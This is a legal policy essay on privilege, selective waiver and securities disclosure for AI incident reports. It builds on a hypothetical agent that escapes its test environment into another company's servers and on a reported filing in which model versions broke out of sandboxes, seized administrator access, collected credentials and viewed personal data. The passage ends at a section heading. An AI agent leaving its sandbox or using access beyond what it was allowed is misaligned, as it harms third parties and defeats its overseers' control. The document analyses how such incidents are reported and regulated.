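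The distinction is harder to apply to an incident report. Suppose Developer A's engineer writes, "The agent reached the internet at 2:14 a.m. because someone had turned off a network filter, which the night team should have noticed." The time and the state of the filter are facts, but "because" introduces a diagnosis and "should have" is a judgment about fault. A judge could black out part of the sentence, but even a bare timeline reveals some analysis. If the engineer picks 40 events from a million lines of logs, her selection shows which events she thinks mattered.

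### Four breach investigations

Hacked companies usually claim both lawyer-client privilege and work-product protection, which covers papers prepared because of an expected lawsuit. An opponent can get these papers if it shows that it substantially needs them and has no reasonable way to get the equivalent, though a lawyer's opinions receive stronger protection.

Federal courts ordered companies to produce forensic reports in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill, PLC* (2021) and *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021). The retailer Target had more success withholding material in *In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2015), which concerned emails and other documents from an investigation rather than a single report.

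| | Who commissioned the work | Stated purpose | Who received the results | What decided the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (mostly protected) | Target's outside lawyers, who hired a team from Verizon | To inform lawyers defending Target in lawsuits | Target's in-house and outside lawyers | A separate, unprivileged investigation had already shown how the breach happened |
| Capital One (produced) | The bank and its law firm, which hired Mandiant | To help the law firm advise the bank | The law firm, then the board, four regulators, an accountant and about 50 employees | Mandiant already had a contract to do the same work |
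| Clark Hill (produced) | The firm's outside lawyers, who hired Duff & Phelps | To help those lawyers give advice and prepare for lawsuits | Lawyers, firm leaders, IT staff and the FBI | No other report explained the attack, and this one gave pages of security advice |
| Rutter's (produced) | The company's outside lawyers, who hired Kroll | To find out whether anyone had compromised data | Rutter's itself | The contract described a factual inquiry, and an executive said he hadn't contemplated lawsuits |

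Capital One had kept Mandiant, a security firm, under contract since 2015. After the breach in 2019, a new agreement put Mandiant under the direction of the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton but described the same services. Lawsuits were plainly likely, but to protect Mandiant's report, the bank also had to show that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of lawsuits, and it couldn't. It had classed Mandiant's retainer as a "business critical" expense. It paid for later work from its cybersecurity budget and afterward relabeled those payments as legal expenses.

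Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) cites an earlier ruling against the health insurer Premera on similar grounds. Mandiant had begun reporting to Premera's lawyers and labeling its communications "privileged", but its work had not changed.

Clark Hill, a law firm, tried to follow Target's example. It said its usual security vendor had investigated for business reasons while Duff & Phelps worked separately for the lawyers. But Judge Boasberg found no evidence that the usual vendor had produced any findings. Clark Hill had also told the plaintiff, a former client, that its understanding of the attack came "solely" from its lawyers and their consultants. If the court had accepted its privilege claim, the firm could have withheld its entire account of the attack.

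Target had two separate investigations. One Verizon team worked for Target's lawyers and another worked for the credit card companies, and the teams didn't discuss the substance of the lawyers' investigation with each other. The plaintiffs, a group of financial institutions, had the second team's report and forensic images (exact copies of computer data), so the judge saw little need to give them the lawyers' material. But he ordered Target to hand over its chief executive's updates to the board, because they concerned business rather than legal advice. He limited his ruling to the documents he had read.

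In *Rutter's*, the company's vice president of technology declared that the report might not have been necessary without the threat of litigation or the legal duty to notify people affected by the breach. The court answered in a footnote that only litigation counts toward protection. An analysis that A writes because a reporting law requires it could fail the same test. A law that requires the engineer's analysis without protecting it may therefore leave A with less protection than it had before.

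### How secrecy changes the report

These rulings can reward companies for keeping a report away from the people who need it. The credit bureau Experian succeeded in protecting its Mandiant report partly because its lawyers had withheld the full version from the team responding to the breach. After the *Clark Hill* decision, an article on LexBlog advised companies to leave repair recommendations out of the lawyers' report and focus it on "assisting counsel, not improving data security". It also warned that sharing the report with law enforcement could waive privilege. Engineers may not always follow such advice from lawyers, but a report written that way would be of little use in preventing another incident.

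Capital One warned that the ruling would push companies to stop keeping security firms on retainer, or to hire unfamiliar ones after a breach. The court replied that companies could use different vendors, different contracts or different teams. A bank can probably do that, but Developer A would find it harder because the few people who understand why its agent escaped may be the ones who built it.

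A recent Sixth Circuit decision about internal investigations at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, is more favorable to companies. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), companies that share forensic findings should still be ready to show that they disclosed only facts, and only to non-adverse recipients bound to confidentiality. Most engineering investigations start with a company's own staff in charge, and an article in the National Law Review says a company may still lose protection if its security staff run the investigation and a lawyer only reviews the finished report.

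### The road-safety statute

Congress has dealt with a similar problem in road safety. A federal program pays state and local governments to repair dangerous places on their roads, but they must first do a survey to find them. According to a legal digest from the National Academies Press, states refused to comply with the program's requirements to gather information because they feared liability. Someone hurt at an intersection could sue and use a survey that listed it among the county's most dangerous as strong evidence.

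In 1987, Congress barred the use of these surveys and data as evidence in damages suits over accidents at the places they described. Some state courts held that plaintiffs could still obtain the material in discovery, so Congress added discovery to the bar in 1991. Other courts protected only documents that an agency had generated itself, so in 1995 Congress extended the bar to material "collected" for the program. An AI statute could avoid similar amendments by covering discovery, evidence and collected material from the start.

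*Pierce County v. Guillen* arose from a 1996 car accident that killed Clementina Guillen-Alejandre at an intersection in Washington State. The county had applied twice for federal money to improve the intersection and won approval three weeks after she died. Her husband asked for the intersection's accident records. The county refused, arguing that every copy became protected once its public works department had collected the records for the application. Her husband argued that the law protected only what that department had created.

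The Supreme Court unanimously chose a reading between these two. Under that reading, the public works department could withhold an accident report it had collected for the program, but the sheriff could not withhold the same report if he had collected it only for law enforcement. The Court said it reads such privileges narrowly because they impede the search for truth. It also found no sign that Congress wanted to leave plaintiffs worse off than if the program had never existed.

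The Court then upheld Congress's power to impose the rule on state courts. Congress may protect interstate commerce, and it could reasonably have believed that the statute would lead to more diligent data collection and franker discussion of hazards. The Court did not decide whether the statute violated the Tenth Amendment by intruding on states' control of their courts. Congress would be wise to record its evidence that fear of lawsuits discourages AI incident reports, as it had evidence that states were reluctant to collect data on road hazards.

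The sheriff and the public works department belonged to the same county, so the Court's distinction could also apply to two teams at Developer A. Logs kept by the team running the test would stay discoverable, while the reporting team's copies would be protected. But Developer A could get around this by giving the reporting team sole custody of the logs. According to the National Academies Press digest, the road statute protects even raw data held by a transportation agency if the agency collected it for a protected purpose. An AI statute that borrowed the words "compiled or collected" should therefore say that original logs are discoverable no matter who holds them.

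### Purpose or content?

The sole-purpose test in Moran's bill would usually leave the engineer's analysis open to Company B, and slightly looser wording wouldn't change that. Representative Latta's antitrust amendment loosens "exclusive purpose" by allowing for something "insubstantial", but an engineer's wish to prevent another escape is too substantial to qualify.

A primary-purpose test would protect more of the engineer's work, but the parties would argue about which purpose was primary. Judges would look at contracts, budgets and distribution lists, as they did in the breach cases, and A might not learn whether the work was protected until years after the engineer had to decide how frank to be. *Upjohn* warned that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all". A would also have a reason to label every investigation as preparation for an incident report, and B would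 have to pay lawyers to challenge the labels.

With a two-part form, protection would depend on what a passage contains rather than why someone wrote it. The fact section would describe what the agent did, what the staff did and knew, and what harm followed, and Company B could obtain it in discovery. The analysis section would contain judgments made after the event about causes, faults and repairs, and Company A could withhold it. Moving a fact into the analysis section would not protect it. If the parties disagreed about a passage, a judge could read it in private, as the judges did in *Target* and *Clark Hill*.

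| Item | Section | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, alerts and safeguard settings | Facts | They existed before anyone investigated |
| Times of the escape and its discovery | Facts | They describe events |
| A chat message warning about the test environment | Facts | It shows what staff knew |
| The engineer's explanation of why the safeguard failed | Analysis | It is a judgment made after the event |
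| Repairs that A considered | Analysis | Engineers need to discuss bad options too |
| Repairs that A made | Facts | They are A's conduct, though evidence rules limit their use to prove negligence |
| Transcripts of the agent's work | Facts | They record the event as it happened |
| Evaluation results from before the incident | Facts | They show what A could have known |
| Evaluation results from after the incident | Analysis, with an exception for need | A ran the tests to find the cause |
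| AI-written root-cause analysis | Depends on when and why A generated it | It may be a routine alert or part of the investigation |

Many models write out reasoning before they act. This reasoning belongs with the facts, even if it looks like analysis, because the model produced it during the event. For example, an agent might have written that it was leaving the test environment to finish its task faster, though this may not accurately explain its behavior. If the engineer later asks the model why it left, the exchange fits better in the analysis section, because her questions reveal her theories.

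Evaluation results are harder to classify as fact or analysis when A runs the tests after the incident. Suppose the engineer repeats the test 100 times and the agent escapes 12 times. That count is a fact, but A might not have run the test if B could use the result. B can't easily repeat the test without A's model. A statute could borrow the work-product rule and protect the result unless B shows a substantial need for it.

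A purpose test works particularly badly for an AI-written root-cause analysis. If A's monitoring software generates a diagnosis after every failure, a court would probably treat it as an ordinary business document, as in *Capital One*. The usual argument that fear of lawsuits makes people less candid is also weaker for software, although A's managers might switch it off if they fear a lawsuit. A sensible rule would treat automatic diagnoses as facts, especially those that staff received before or during the incident, because they show what A had been warned about. A diagnosis that the engineer requests for the investigation would get the same protection as her own.

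### Keeping the logs

The two-part form would let A's engineers share a frank analysis with the colleagues who have to make the repairs. B would lose access to that analysis, but it would gain a readable chronology and could hire its own expert to work out the cause. The expert would need good records, because perhaps nobody at A was watching when its agent entered B's servers. In *Upjohn*, by contrast, the IRS could question the people who knew about the payments.

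The statute should therefore require A to preserve the logs, transcripts, safeguard settings and exact model version for a fixed period after it discovers an incident. Courts can already penalize a company that loses electronic evidence when it should expect a lawsuit, but A may not expect one after a near miss. A preservation duty would also help A, because a court has less reason to order A to disclose its analysis when B has the raw evidence, as in *Target*.

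The fact section would discourage candor. The engineer would have to record, in a document that B's lawyers will read, that a colleague ignored a warning, and A might be tempted to leave that out. Requiring an executive to certify that the section omits no important known fact would reduce that risk. Congress could instead protect the whole report, as Moran's bill does, and make B reconstruct events from the logs. The Court in *Guillen* recognized a similar aim when it said the road program was not meant to be an "effort-free tool" for plaintiffs. But millions of lines of AI logs may be nearly useless to a small company without a guide, so a discoverable fact section is probably fairer. A should be able to correct the section as the investigation proceeds, and the statute could stop B from presenting a mistaken first guess as an admission.

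## Bank examinations: giving regulators privileged documents without losing the privilege

In the data-breach cases, companies put lawyers in charge of the investigation to keep the results from plaintiffs. If Developer A did the same and a court accepted the arrangement, the best explanation of why its agent escaped might be in the lawyer's memo, which an AI regulator would want to read. But if A handed over the memo, Company B would argue that A had given up the privilege, and almost every federal appeals court that has considered the question would agree. A federal statute lets banks show privileged documents to their examiners without this risk.

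### The split between the courts

A statute protecting AI incident reports would need a rule called selective waiver, under which a company that shows a privileged document to a regulator keeps the privilege against everyone else. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, created this rule in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978). Diversified had given the SEC a memorandum and a report by its lawyers in response to a subpoena, and its opponent in a civil suit then sought the same documents. The court held that Diversified had waived the privilege only toward the SEC. It worried that companies might otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate them.

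In *In re Qwest Communications International Inc* (2006), the Tenth Circuit was not persuaded by the Eighth Circuit's one-paragraph explanation. The SEC and the Justice Department had been investigating Qwest, a telephone company, while shareholders sued it over many of the same events. Qwest gave the two agencies 220,000 pages of privileged documents and held back another 390,000. Both agencies had signed confidentiality agreements, but these let them disclose the documents whenever that would further their duties. The Justice Department could also pass the documents to other federal, state and local agencies without recording where they went. Some of the documents became evidence in a criminal trial. The Tenth Circuit let the shareholders have the 220,000 pages, except for the lawyers' opinions.

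Qwest had argued that without selective waiver, companies would stop cooperating with investigators. The court replied that Qwest itself had cooperated, even though it knew about the shareholders' suit and knew that nearly every court had rejected the rule. The Justice Department took no position when asked. The privilege exists to encourage clients to be candid with their lawyers, and the court also doubted that selective waiver would make them more candid. Employees might tell a company lawyer less if the company could give their statements to prosecutors without losing the privilege.

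The Ninth Circuit's *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (2012) arose from a dispute over the rights to Superman. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer and film producer, was working with the heirs of Superman's creators against DC Comics. A lawyer who had briefly worked for him copied his files and sent them to DC. Toberoff later asked federal prosecutors to investigate. At his request, they issued a grand jury subpoena for the documents, with a letter promising not to share them outside government unless the law or a court order required it. Toberoff handed over all the documents unredacted, and DC promptly demanded them too.

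The Ninth Circuit held that Toberoff had waived the privilege. A promise of confidentiality made long after the legal advice was given could not have encouraged anyone to speak frankly to the lawyer at the time. The subpoena did not make the disclosure involuntary, because he had asked for the subpoena and had never asserted the privilege. It didn't matter that he was the victim of the alleged theft, since victims already have reason to report crimes. By this reasoning, Company B would also lose its privilege if it gave the FBI a memo from its own lawyer about the break-in.

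The Ninth Circuit listed nine other appeals courts that had rejected selective waiver. Its own decision matters most to AI companies because the circuit includes California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. State courts may not offer more protection. The Tenth Circuit cites *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004), in which a California appeals court rejected selective waiver, again despite a confidentiality agreement.

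### What Congress did for banks

Bank examiners visit often and request many documents, including lawyers' reviews of whether the bank is obeying the law. In 2006, Congress added a clause to the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, now section 1828(x) of Title 12, that protects privilege when banks hand over such documents. It applies when "any person" submits "any information" to a federal banking agency, a state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority "for any purpose" in the course of supervision or regulation. The submission does not affect any privilege the person may claim against anyone other than the regulator that received the information.

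The Senate Banking Committee's *Financial Services Regulatory Relief Act of 2006* (2006) describes the clause in one sentence, as part of a bill to reduce the regulatory burden on banks. Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* explains more specifically that banks no longer have to choose between making a disclosure their regulator requires and keeping the privilege. Regulators have a reason to want this too. As the D.C. Circuit explained in 1992, bank supervision is informal and more or less continuous, so it depends on bankers answering examiners openly.

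The clause listed the agencies it covered, and within a few years the list was out of date. In 2011 a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), took over part of the supervision of large banks, but Congress had not added it to section 1828(x). The CFPB told banks in January 2012 that giving it privileged documents would not waive the privilege, because they had no choice about answering its requests. It then wrote a rule with the same effect as the statute. In that rule, *Confidential Treatment of Privileged Information* (2012), the CFPB reports that several commenters wanted it to wait for Congress, and that some doubted it had the power to compel privileged documents at all.

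Congress settled the matter that December with *H. R. 4014* (U.S. Congress, 2012), which does little more than insert the CFPB's name in two places. Representative Bill Huizenga, who wrote the bill, called it a way to close a loophole (Hamilton, 2012, *Senate Passes and Clears for President*).

Responsibility for AI incidents could move in the same way. Bills and White House plans have already proposed giving it to the Secretary of Commerce, a new Under Secretary, NIST and a Pentagon official. An AI clause that names one office might need an amendment after every reorganization. Covering any agency that receives incident reports under federal law would be safer.

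Section 1828(x) also provides that nothing in it implies a waiver of privilege in situations it doesn't cover. The CFPB relied on that sentence in 2012, when critics argued that Congress had deliberately left the agency out of the section. An AI statute needs the same sentence, because judges might otherwise treat any gap in its coverage as deliberate.

### Why there is no general rule

In 2006, the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts the federal evidence rules proposed selective waiver for everyone, as part of a new Rule 502. By May 2007 it had separated that provision from the rest of the rule, and in 2008 Congress enacted Rule 502 without selective waiver.

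Some lawyers for companies opposed selective waiver, even though it was supposed to help their clients. They already complained of a "culture of waiver", in which prosecutors expected privileged documents as proof of cooperation. If a company could share documents with prosecutors without having to give them to plaintiffs, it would have one less reason to refuse. Plaintiffs also stood to lose evidence. The committee left the choice to Congress, which had already rejected a similar proposal from the SEC in 1984.

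Rule 502 mostly limits the damage when a company discloses something:

- If A deliberately gives a federal agency the memo, A usually loses the privilege for the memo but not for its other legal papers on the subject, unless fairness requires the rest to put the memo in context.
- If A attaches the memo by mistake, A keeps the privilege as long as it took reasonable care and acted promptly to fix the error.
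- A federal judge can order that a disclosure connected with a pending case waives nothing, and the order binds other courts, including state courts.

The last of these would rarely help A, because an incident report normally comes before any lawsuit. A company and an agency also cannot use it to arrange selective waiver between themselves. The Ninth Circuit quotes a statement by Congress that ruled this out.

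### What an AI clause would have to settle

A clause stating only that reporting "waives no privilege", roughly like the one in Moran's bill, leaves several questions for courts to decide.

The clause should cover voluntary as well as compelled disclosure, because courts readily treat a disclosure as voluntary. Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* describes a case in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave privileged documents to a Defense Department audit agency and argued that its contracts required it to. The First Circuit held that MIT had chosen that obligation by becoming a defense contractor. Under a reporting law that requires facts about the incident but not legal advice, A would be in a similar position if it included the memo in its report. The CFPB's rule avoids the problem by protecting privileged information however the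 agency obtained it.

A rule that sharing a document with a regulator doesn't waive privilege is different from a power to demand the document. Bank regulators say they can compel privileged material, and NYU's *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* disputes this. The AI statute should say whether it gives the regulator that power or only protects against waiver. A reasonable limit would be the CFPB's practice of asking for privileged information only when it matters to the agency's supervision and the agency can't practicably get the same information elsewhere. In most AI incidents, the regulator could get what it needs from the logs and the engineer, without privileged documents.

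An AI incident statute needs to define "privilege." Consumer Finance Monitor's *House passes partial legislative fix for CFPB privilege waiver issue* (2012) warned that the banking statute might not protect work product unless it was also a lawyer-client communication. The CFPB reads "privilege" to include work product, but a drafter can name both work product and lawyer-client communications in the definition.

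Once the first agency has the memo, it may share it with others. A second clause in banking law, section 1821(t), lets certain agencies pass information to other federal agencies without waiving any privilege. Debevoise's *New Law Protects Privileged Information Submitted to the CFPB from Waiver Claims* (2012) notes that the CFPB's rule also covers transfers to state agencies, including Attorneys General. The receiving agency must keep the information confidential and can't disclose it again without the CFPB's consent. Qwest had no such control over its documents, and the Tenth Circuit counted that heavily against it. An AI clause could copy the consent requirement and add a log of every transfer.

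Documents shared with outside investigators are harder to protect, and the banking statute is little help because it lists only government bodies. OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face breach, and the FRONTIER Act would require some developers to hire licensed assessors. If A's lawyer hires an expert to help her give legal advice, the privilege generally extends to the expert. But an independent investigator's job is to assess A rather than help its lawyer, so showing one the memo would probably waive the lawyer-client privilege. Work-product protection is harder to lose, because a company usually waives it only by disclosing the document to an adversary or in a way that makes an adversary likely to get it. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that Dow Chemical had not waived work-product protection by showing a document to its independent auditor.

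Without a clause covering investigators, A's lawyers would tell it not to show them anything privileged. But a clause covering every consultant A called independent would be too broad. Congress could limit the clause to investigators whom the regulator appoints or the law requires, and to others who agree in writing to keep the material confidential and give their findings to the regulator.

The clause will work in state courts only if it mentions them, or at least mentions state privileges. The banking statute preserves privileges "under Federal or State law", and the CFPB says its matching rule governs waiver claims in both federal and state courts. Without such language, A could withhold the memo from B in a federal case but have to hand it over in a California one.

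Under the banking statute, the regulator may use the memo against A, since the bank keeps its privilege only against parties other than the regulator. Fisher makes the same point about the CFPB's rule, and the CFPB has said it doesn't intend to limit its own use of such information in court, subject to protective orders. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* adds that bank regulators can fully question a bank's in-house lawyers, which investigators from the SEC or the Justice Department usually can't.

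That arrangement would be bad for A. The memo from A's lawyer assesses A's legal exposure, so the regulator could use it to guide an enforcement case, and if the memo were used as evidence at an open hearing, it would become public anyway. If A expected this, its staff might tell the lawyer less. A better rule for AI would let the regulator use the memo to stop a continuing danger, but not to prove a violation or set a penalty. The regulator could still use the logs to prove the violation.

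### Sharing to win favor

The D.C. Circuit stated the main objection to selective waiver in 1981, when it said that a client can't "pick and choose among his opponents". For example, Company A could give the regulator a memo that made it look careful, withhold a worse one, and ask for leniency. Company B would then face an opponent whom the regulator had cleared based on documents B couldn't read. The Sixth Circuit added in 2002 that private lawsuits also help enforce the law, so a rule that favors the government's investigation over the plaintiff's harms the public interest.

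Judge Danny Boggs, dissenting in the Sixth Circuit case, argued that without selective waiver a company usually won't show its privileged documents to anyone, so plaintiffs are no better off and the government knows less. *Qwest* is some evidence against this, since the company shared 220,000 pages without any protection and the plaintiffs got them.

But Qwest was under criminal investigation and had a lot to gain by cooperating. A developer with a near miss that nobody else knows about has little to gain from reporting it, so its lawyers would have no reason to risk the privilege. Boggs is probably right about that developer, even if he was wrong about companies like Qwest. The banking statute fits this distinction, because it covers routine supervision and does not mention criminal investigations. According to the Tenth Circuit, state legislatures have also tended to allow selective waiver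 for particular kinds of disclosure, such as environmental self-audits and reports to insurance commissioners.

A narrow clause would still let A give the regulator only its most favorable memo. Rule 502's fairness test suggests a remedy. If A volunteers one privileged document, the regulator could demand any others on the same subject that it needs for a fair picture, and each would get the same protection. A should also lose the protection if it cites the memo in its own defense or tells the public that its lawyers found no fault, so that B can read the memo and check the claim.

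## Anthropic as a listed company: securities disclosure and confidential reports

A clause like the one for banks would let Developer A show its lawyer's memo to a regulator and still withhold it from Company B. The clause wouldn't change what A must tell investors if A is publicly traded, because securities law has no general exception for facts that a company has reported to the government in confidence. Anthropic had to consider these duties in October 2026, when it filed publicly to list its shares on Nasdaq, weeks after disclosing several incidents.

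### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The SEC lets companies keep such drafts private while its staff review them, but a company must publish them at least 15 days before presenting the offering to investors. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Reuters saw a confidential version.

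The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on October 26. Its "risk factors" section, which describes what could hurt the investment, takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

Some of those risks had already materialized. As Almazora describes the filing, four models broke out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. During cybersecurity testing with an outside partner, someone had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. One early model version found a stored password, took administrator control of another organization's system, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected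 and suspended some of its cybersecurity tests. Merken and Scarcella had reported in September on Anthropic's account of break-ins at three companies, although Almazora calls these failures previously undisclosed.

Anthropic therefore told investors the cause, the duration, the harm and its response, which is more than California's incident form covers. Once it decided to sell shares, the company would have gained little from having those facts kept secret in a government file.

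The filing also disclosed the FTC's demand for documents about consumer protection, privacy and product safety. Anthropic warned that people might sue it for negligence or failure to warn if autonomous agents caused harm. It added that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole industry, could cover, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

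A company has a strong legal reason to be this thorough in a registration statement. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the rules required. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The test applies on the day the statement takes effect, so a company has to keep it current until then. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week after the original. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found that Anthropic had added a warning that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

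### When is an incident material?

Most disclosure duties cover only material facts. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court defined a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it held that the materiality of an event that might happen depends on both its probability and its size.

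Suppose Company B has a $10 million claim against a developer as large as Anthropic, which had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The claim is about 0.06% of that revenue, so few investors would care. But if the break-in also creates a 5% chance that regulators will keep the developer's models off the market for a quarter, the expected revenue loss is about $850 million. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists other ways an incident could cost investors money, including higher security costs, slower deployments and damage to the trust of business customers.

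*Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) is the closest Supreme Court precedent for AI incident reports. Zicam, a cold remedy, brought in about 70% of Matrixx's sales. Doctors had told the company about patients who lost their sense of smell after using it. Matrixx argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant, and so couldn't be material. The Court rejected that test, but it also said that the mere existence of such reports doesn't make them material, which depends on their source, content and context. A near miss that A reports out of caution may therefore be immaterial, while a single escape could be material if it shows that a safeguard used in all of A's products doesn't work.

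### Four business days

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form listed companies use for urgent announcements, has required disclosure of material cybersecurity incidents since December 2023. A company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact within four business days of deciding that it is material. It must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident.

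The company may leave out technical details that would impede its response, and Item 1.05 doesn't require it to disclose a root cause. A would therefore have to disclose the date of its incident and the effect on its business in an 8-K, but usually not the engineer's analysis.

The company can wait longer only if the U.S. Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. The Attorney General can add up to 30 more, and then up to another 60 in extraordinary circumstances involving national security. AT&T received two such delays in 2024 after hackers took call records covering nearly all its mobile customers. It disclosed the theft almost three months after learning of it. To get a delay, a company has to explain the incident to the FBI, so A would be reporting to the people who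 might investigate it.

### Whose cybersecurity incident is it?

Item 1.05 may not cover Developer A's incident. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized occurrence "on or conducted through" a company's information systems that jeopardizes those systems or the information in them. A's agent ran on A's computers, so the break-in was conducted through A's systems, but the systems it jeopardized belonged to Company B.

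Hoefer points out that the federal practices published in October make the same distinction, with an AI system as the source of a control incident and a computer system or its data as the target of a cybersecurity incident. The SEC wrote Item 1.05 for companies that are targets, so if B is listed, it has the clearer duty to file, and its 8-K could reveal what A had reported in confidence.

A might still have to file in two situations. The first is if the agent damaged A's own systems on its way out, for example by altering A's monitoring software. The SEC has said that an accident can be an unauthorized occurrence, so nobody needs to have attacked A. The second is if A kept its own models or data on B's servers. The definition covers systems that a company uses but doesn't own, so a break-in there could be A's incident as well as B's.

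Otherwise A could announce the event voluntarily under Item 8.01, which covers anything a company thinks investors would want to know. The false visa applications would probably belong there, if anywhere, since nobody's systems were compromised.

### Silence, half-truths and SolarWinds

Shareholders who think a company misled them usually sue under the SEC's antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5. Part (b) of the rule prohibits false statements and omissions that make a company's other statements misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that silence alone doesn't violate part (b).

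Macquarie's subsidiary stored a high-sulfur fuel oil for customers, and a new international limit on sulfur in ship fuel threatened that business. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its filings, even though SEC rules require companies to disclose known trends. Its shares fell about 41% after it announced a drop in storage contracts. The Court held that investors could sue under part (b) only if the omission had turned something Macquarie did say into a half-truth. Justice Sotomayor compared silence to a child not mentioning that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child saying only that he had dessert. The Court didn't decide whether silence could violate the rule's other two parts. It noted that section 11 covers pure omissions, and that the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules.

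So if A says nothing about the break-in, shareholders have a weak case under part (b), even if A should have filed an 8-K. Under SEC rules, a late Item 1.05 filing also does not by itself create liability under Rule 10b-5. But a listed developer usually says something about safety, and each claim about its safeguards can become a half-truth.

The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security in 2023, after Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's network software, which thousands of businesses and government agencies used. Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He found that SolarWinds' risk factors had warned investors adequately, and that the company didn't have to revise them after two customers reported suspicious activity. He also rejected the SEC's challenge to the company's first 8-K about the hack, filed two days after SolarWinds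 learned of it, and took account of how little the company knew by then.

One fraud claim survived, over a statement on SolarWinds' website that it had strong passwords and access controls. Employees had been describing serious weaknesses in internal messages and presentations while the statement was posted. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent. A's engineer could supply the same kind of evidence if she wrote that safeguards A had advertised were weak.

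Courts in California may be stricter about risk factors. *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (Ninth Circuit, 2021) concerned a flaw that had exposed the data of Google+ users. An internal memo warned that disclosing it would attract regulators' attention. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. The court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has come true. The fact that Google had already fixed the flaw didn't change the result. If A's next quarterly report warns that agents "could" escape, it should also say that one already has.

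### Telling some investors first

Regulation FD stops a listed company from giving material information to market professionals, or to shareholders who can be expected to trade on it, before everyone else. If the company discloses such information to them deliberately, it must inform the public at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, it has 24 hours or until the next day's trading begins, whichever is later.

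An incident report to a government agency doesn't trigger this rule, because an agency is neither a market professional nor a shareholder. Warning business partners is riskier. According to the cover of Anthropic's S-1, strategic business partners are the main holders of one class of its shares, so warning one about a dangerous agent might also give a shareholder inside information. Anthropic can avoid a violation by first getting the partner's express agreement to keep the warning confidential.

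### A calendar for Developer A

Suppose Developer A is listed and the FRONTIER Act, with its 72-hour deadline, has become law. The agent altered A's own monitoring software on its way to B's servers, so Item 1.05 probably applies.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 1 | The agent enters B's servers, and A's staff notice | The 72 hours begin; A must start assessing materiality |
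| Thursday, March 4 | A files its confidential report | Officials know about the break-in, but investors don't |
| Tuesday, March 9 | A's chief executive tells a conference that its test environments are "fully isolated" | Investors now have a false statement to sue over |
| Wednesday, March 10 | The engineer finishes her analysis; two large customers suspend their contracts | The incident looks more clearly material |
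| Friday, March 12 | A decides that the incident is material | The four business days begin |
| Thursday, March 18 | A files its 8-K, and its shares fall 15% | The public learns the date, the nature of the incident and its likely cost |
| Late March | A shareholder sues for everyone who bought shares from March 9 until the 8-K | A moves to dismiss, which normally stops discovery |
| Early 2028 | The judge lets the case continue | The shareholder can demand the incident report |

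The report would help the shareholder because it shows that A knew about the escape five days before its chief executive spoke. The shareholder could also use it to argue that A took too long to decide the incident was material.

But the shareholder needs evidence long before 2028. Since 1995, a federal statute has required investors to plead specific facts that strongly suggest deliberate or reckless deception. It also normally suspends discovery until a judge finds their complaint sufficient, though the judge can lift the suspension to preserve evidence or prevent undue prejudice. In *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2002), a federal judge in New York lifted it for documents the company had already given to government investigators. Other judges have refused similar requests. A's report might therefore be easier to get early than documents A had never shared.

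The shareholder might also inspect corporate records before suing. Delaware, where Anthropic and many other companies are incorporated, narrowed the right to inspect in 2025 to a list of mostly formal records. The list includes materials given to the board, so a shareholder with a proper purpose could probably see the report if A's directors had received a copy.

Anthropic's shareholders have another possible claim because the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against the interests of the people it affects. Under Delaware law, holders of at least $2 million of a listed company's shares can sue to enforce that duty. The 1995 limits on discovery wouldn't apply to such a suit. Moran's bill would keep A's report out of any of these cases brought against A itself.

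### Fitting the two systems together

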